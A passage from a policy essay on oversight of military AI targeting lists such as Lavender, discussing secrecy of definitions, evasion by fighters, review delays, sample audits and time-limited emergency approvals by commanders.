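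Since 2010, people on the UN's sanctions list for al-Qaeda and the Islamic State have been able to ask an independent ombudsperson to examine their case, even though some of the evidence is secret. This works because the list is public and a frozen bank account can be unfrozen. But an army that told a suspected rocket crew they were listed would lose track of them. The closest substitute is an official who can see the files and whose job is to argue against the label, perhaps using staff lists from hospitals and civil defence services. That official still wouldn't know things that only the listed person could explain, such as having bought his phone secondhand.

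### Secrecy, evasion and delay

Militaries have good reasons to hide how they find people. An exposed informant may be killed, and an enemy who learns which communications analysts can intercept will stop using them. But some parts of a definition record are less sensitive than others. The American manual, the Israeli Supreme Court's judgment and the Israeli military's statement already contain public tests of membership. A government could publish the definition, its legal basis and the excluded groups, and restrict the features, thresholds, sources and test results to people with security clearance.

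The training data may not follow the published definition, as the reports about Lavender's training suggest. Somebody with clearance has to compare the two, and the public has to trust that person. Relying on that trust is a drawback of secrecy, but having nobody make the comparison would be worse.

The risk of evasion is a stronger reason to withhold features than to withhold definitions. Fighters who learn that changing phones often raises their scores can keep the same phone and go on fighting. But if they learn that the definition covers only people with a combat role, the surest way to fall outside it is to stop fighting, which is what the army wants. Under the sample record, a fighter who takes a job at the water office still counts as a fighter, because the exclusion does not cover people who also have a combat role.

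A fighter posing as a clerk is harder to find if analysts give clerks less attention. An armed group that knows this may hide its men among the clerks, and some would probably escape. The military can respond by looking for evidence of what individual clerks do. Treating every clerk as an operative would also defeat the disguise, but it would give up the distinction that the label is supposed to express. The group could also easily evade that rule by taking its fighters off the payroll.

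Critics of the Pentagon's civilian-protection program argue, in ProPublica's summary, that the laws of war and targeting rules already protect civilians and that more oversight "could have a chilling effect" on commanders who need to adapt quickly. The risk of delay is greatest when a new approval is needed in the middle of a war. Checking a random sample of 200 of the 2,000 names in the threshold example would estimate the share of fighters to within about 7 percentage points. At 20 minutes a file, ten analysts could finish in under seven hours, though a commander and a lawyer may take longer to agree on what the sample means.

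In emergencies that do not allow even that, a commander could have the power to approve a wider definition for 72 hours, provided that the record names the commander and the tests begin at once. After 72 hours, the system would return to the last approved definition, so the army would still have a list to work from. Commanders could abuse this power by renewing the approval every three days. Allowing only one renewal, and requiring a superior outside the campaign to approve any further extension, would make that harder but would not prevent it if the superior also wanted more targets.
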